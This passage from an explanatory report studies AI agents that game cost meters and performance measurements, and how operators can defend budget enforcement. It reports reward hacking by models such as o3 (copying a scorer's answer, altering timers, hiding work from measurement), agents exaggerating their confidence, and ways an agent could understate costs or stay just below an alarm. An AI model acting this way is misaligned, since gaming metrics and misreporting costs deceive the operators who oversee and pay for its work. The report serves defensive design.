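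Better measurement did not always solve the problem. Solaris already kept exact records of processor time, but its scheduler used the sampled ones. Exact accounting was enough in Linux 2.4 but not in Linux 2.6, which also gave priority to programs that paused often. Tsafrir and colleagues fixed Linux 2.6 with a patch that added almost no overhead.

Four years later, *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Attacks in Cloud Computing* (Zhou, Goel and colleagues, 2011) reported the same flaw in Xen, software that divides one physical machine among several customers. In the researchers' laboratory, one customer's virtual machine could take up to 98 percent of a processor. On Amazon's cloud, a virtual machine capped at about 40 percent reached 85 percent, although Amazon's changes to Xen protected the other customers. Amazon then fixed the flaw, and the researchers confirmed that the fix worked.

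### Models that game their measurements

People designed those attacks, but AI models now find similar gaps without being asked to. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model pursues a measured score without doing the intended work.

METR found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gamed the scoring in 0.7 percent of runs on one large collection of software tasks, and in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The rate across all of RE-Bench was more than 43 times higher than on the software tasks, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring program there. In a small replication, BlueDot ran o3 ten times on one of METR's tasks, speeding up a training script, and the model gamed the scoring in all ten runs.

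In one of METR's speed tests, o3 submitted a program that copied the correct answer from the scorer and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this fitted what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. So o3 probably didn't misunderstand the task, but its answers don't show whether it planned to cheat or followed a trained habit that it could recognize afterward. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. METR knew of only one comparable case among its human testers, though a few of them had started their clocks late.

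*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) provides the closest evidence, though it scores agents on how fast their programs run on a graphics processor, not on whether they stay within a resource budget. Its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5 percent of the total). In 3.3 percent of all submissions, agents altered the functions that measure time, and in 2.5 percent they put work where the timer didn't record it. Another 1.6 percent replayed a saved answer while the timer ran. The most common exploit, at 6.4 percent, was using less precise arithmetic than the task required, which lowers the quality of the work but doesn't interfere with the timing.

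The problem has continued in later models. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks each and found 105 cases of unprompted gaming. Every model gamed at least three tasks. The gaming rate was 30.5 percent on tasks that covered a whole research process and 2.9 percent on more specific ones, so an overall average would be a poor guide to the rate for any particular job.

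An agent's attempts to exploit the gap may fail. Agents in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming tasks, persistently tried to game the scoring over 1,300 runs, but none of the exploits that the audit identified earned a reward. The audit could count only attempts that left traces, so there may have been more.

In most of these tests, a better reading directly improved the agent's score. An agent under a budget gains from a low reading only if the limit would otherwise keep it from something else, such as finishing its task. Wanting to finish may be a strong enough motive. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that sacrifice safety to complete the task when budgets are too small or deadlines too close.

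### Has anyone tested budget exploitation directly?

No published study seems to have tested whether an agent that knows how an enforcer estimates and meters its costs will exploit the difference, though several come close.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had an open model repair 136 small programs, four times each. With no stated budget, it used an average of 10,088 tokens per run. When the instructions gave an unenforced budget of 1,532 tokens, it used 9,281, about six times the stated amount. When software enforced the budget, average use fell to about 600 tokens, whether or not the model knew about the limit. Because stating the budget had so little effect, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would try to get around a limit.

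Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, had leading language models plan trips within a budget. The plans exceeded the limit in 15 to 30 percent of cases, usually only slightly, even though a checker had compared them with the agent's own cost scenarios. Every plan from an early version of the researchers' own planning software passed the software's internal checks, but an independent check rejected 22 percent.

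An agent can produce this result unintentionally when it chooses among estimates. Suppose it compares five plans that each actually cost $100, and each estimate is equally likely to be $90 or $110. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is $90, and the agent picks that plan. If its budget is $95, it will usually overspend by $5. Dev and colleagues removed such overruns by checking the chosen plan against fresh cost scenarios. But the check couldn't correct a wrong cost model. When costs varied 25 percent more widely than the model assumed, only 0.7 percent of the approved plans kept to the limit.

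In two other studies, agents distorted their reports of confidence, rather than cost, for gain. *The Confidence Game* (2026) let a model choose how confident to sound after telling it its true chance of being right, which rules out an honest misjudgment of its accuracy. The model bluffed about 72 percent of the time in cases where the study's theory predicts that an agent always will. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents exaggerated their confidence when stated confidence helped determine which of them was selected. An agent that wants an action admitted has a similar reason to understate the action's cost.

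A direct test could give agents the same tasks and the same imperfect meter, but tell only some of them about the gap. If only the informed agents moved their work into the gap, that would be good evidence that they were exploiting it deliberately. The other agents' instructions would need an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because Nabi and colleagues found that adding an unrelated sentence raised the share of programs repaired by 7.2 percentage points.

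### Charging agents for bad estimates

An operator who has to rely on an agent's own estimate could try to make honesty pay. Let *u* be the agent's estimate, which here may be wrong, and let *c* be the actual cost. The operator charges the agent

*u* + *k* × max(*c* − *u*, 0),

so it pays its estimate plus *k* times any overrun.

If the agent raises *u* by one cent, the charge rises by one cent, but if the action overruns, the overrun is one cent smaller, which saves *k* cents. If *p* is the chance of an overrun, the average saving is *kp* cents. Raising *u* therefore lowers the average charge while *kp* is above 1 and increases it once *kp* is below 1, so the average charge is lowest where *p* is 1/*k*. With *k* at 100, the agent minimizes its average charge by setting *u* to the cost that the action has a 1 percent chance of exceeding, which is the 99th percentile.

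The table shows the charge for an action that is equally likely to cost any amount from 0 to 10 cents.

| Estimate | Chance of an overrun | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 50% | 130 cents |
| 9 cents | 10% | 14 cents |
| 9.9 cents | 1% | 9.95 cents |
| 10 cents | 0% | 10 cents |

Once the agent has submitted an estimate of 9.9 cents, it pays the same whether it uses 3 cents or 9, so it has no reason to economize. The operator can fix this by also charging for the actual cost, *c*. This leaves the best estimate unchanged as long as the estimate doesn't affect *c*.

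The charge doesn't create a hard limit, because an action can cost more than the 99th percentile. Over 200 independent actions, the chance of at least one overrun is about 87 percent, and nothing limits how large an overrun can be. The agent has already spent the money when the operator imposes the charge.

The charge also fails if the agent cares more about something else. Suppose 5 cents remain in the budget and finishing the task is worth $2 to the agent. The enforcer refuses the action if the agent gives its honest estimate of 9.9 cents, but admits it if the agent claims 5 cents. The agent then pays $1.30 on average, for an average net gain of 70 cents. An agent can ignore the charge if it has nothing left for the charge to take. So can a model if the charge affects neither its training nor anything else that influences its choices.

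*Strategic Calibration* describes a scoring rule that offsets what an agent gains from a false report. The rule reduced exaggeration when agents had help calculating their payoffs. But the operator has to know how large that gain is, and the guarantee assumes that agents don't cooperate with each other or plan beyond the current round.

If the agent can influence the meter, the charge that strongly encourages honest estimates also strongly encourages tampering. With *k* at 100, hiding one cent of an overrun saves the agent a dollar.

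Real models don't all respond to such incentives in the same way. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran an auction whose rules make a truthful bid the best choice. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's was truthful in only one of 30. Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful at first because the software read the wrong number from its replies. An operator who penalized dishonesty based on those readings would have punished the model for the software's error.

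### Defenses that don't rely on honesty

The simplest defense is to calculate the estimate outside the agent. The formula for a model call already does this, because nothing in it depends on what the agent claims. Chen applies the same principle to side effects. If a request is unclear, Chen's enforcer lists up to five plausible meanings and assigns the largest reserve that any of them requires, so an agent can't reduce the reserve by describing an action vaguely.

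Where no formula exists, the enforcer can estimate costs from past runs. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) sets budgets from ordinary runs of each model on each kind of work and enforces them at a gateway. If the estimator keeps learning from the agent's own runs, the agent regains some influence, because wasteful runs can lead to larger budgets later. The operator can avoid this by using only runs from before the estimates affected how much the agent could do.

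A cap at the supplier limits the damage from a wrong price. In the earlier example, an agent could spend $500 from a $100 budget by using only the mispriced search tool. If the search company cuts the agent off at $20 of real charges, the enforcer records only $4 for those searches. The agent can then spend the other $96 on correctly priced work, for a real total of $116.

Limits also need to cover every route to a resource. Agents in *Agent in a Bottle* can call their own model through a separate interface, and the evaluation counts those calls against the same token budget. Otherwise, an agent could do most of its thinking through uncounted calls. AWS recommends a separate cap on tool calls, since each call can incur a fee and use tokens to process its result.

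Keeping passwords and access keys away from the agent makes other routes harder to use but doesn't close all of them. Chen's guarantee, for example, doesn't cover stolen credentials or hidden channels. Closing a route can also hurt legitimate programs. *SOL-ExecBench* banned a way of running tasks in parallel that can benefit such programs, because agents had used it to hide work from the timer.

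The operator can find the remaining gaps by tracking the ratio of actual to estimated cost for each type of action. An overall average can hide a large error. For example, when a tenth of the recorded spending goes to the mispriced search tool, the overall ratio is 1.4, but the ratio for searches is 5. The operator should also watch how the agent divides its work among tools. A wrong price alone gives the agent no reason to change its habits, so a steady shift toward the most underpriced tool suggests that training or strategy is causing it.

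The actual cost has to come from a record the agent can't alter, such as the supplier's bill. An impossibly low reading is also a warning. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates the fastest time the hardware allows and investigates any program that appears to beat it. An enforcer could similarly investigate a usage report that shows fewer output tokens than the visible reply contains.

An agent that knew the alarm level could stay just below it. If the alarm goes off when any type of action costs more than 1.1 times its estimate, an agent that stays below it can spend at most 1.1 times the recorded amount. An operator with a true limit of $100 can allow for this by giving the enforcer a budget of about $90. But the alarm can't go off before the bill arrives, so until then the operator still depends on the supplier's cap.
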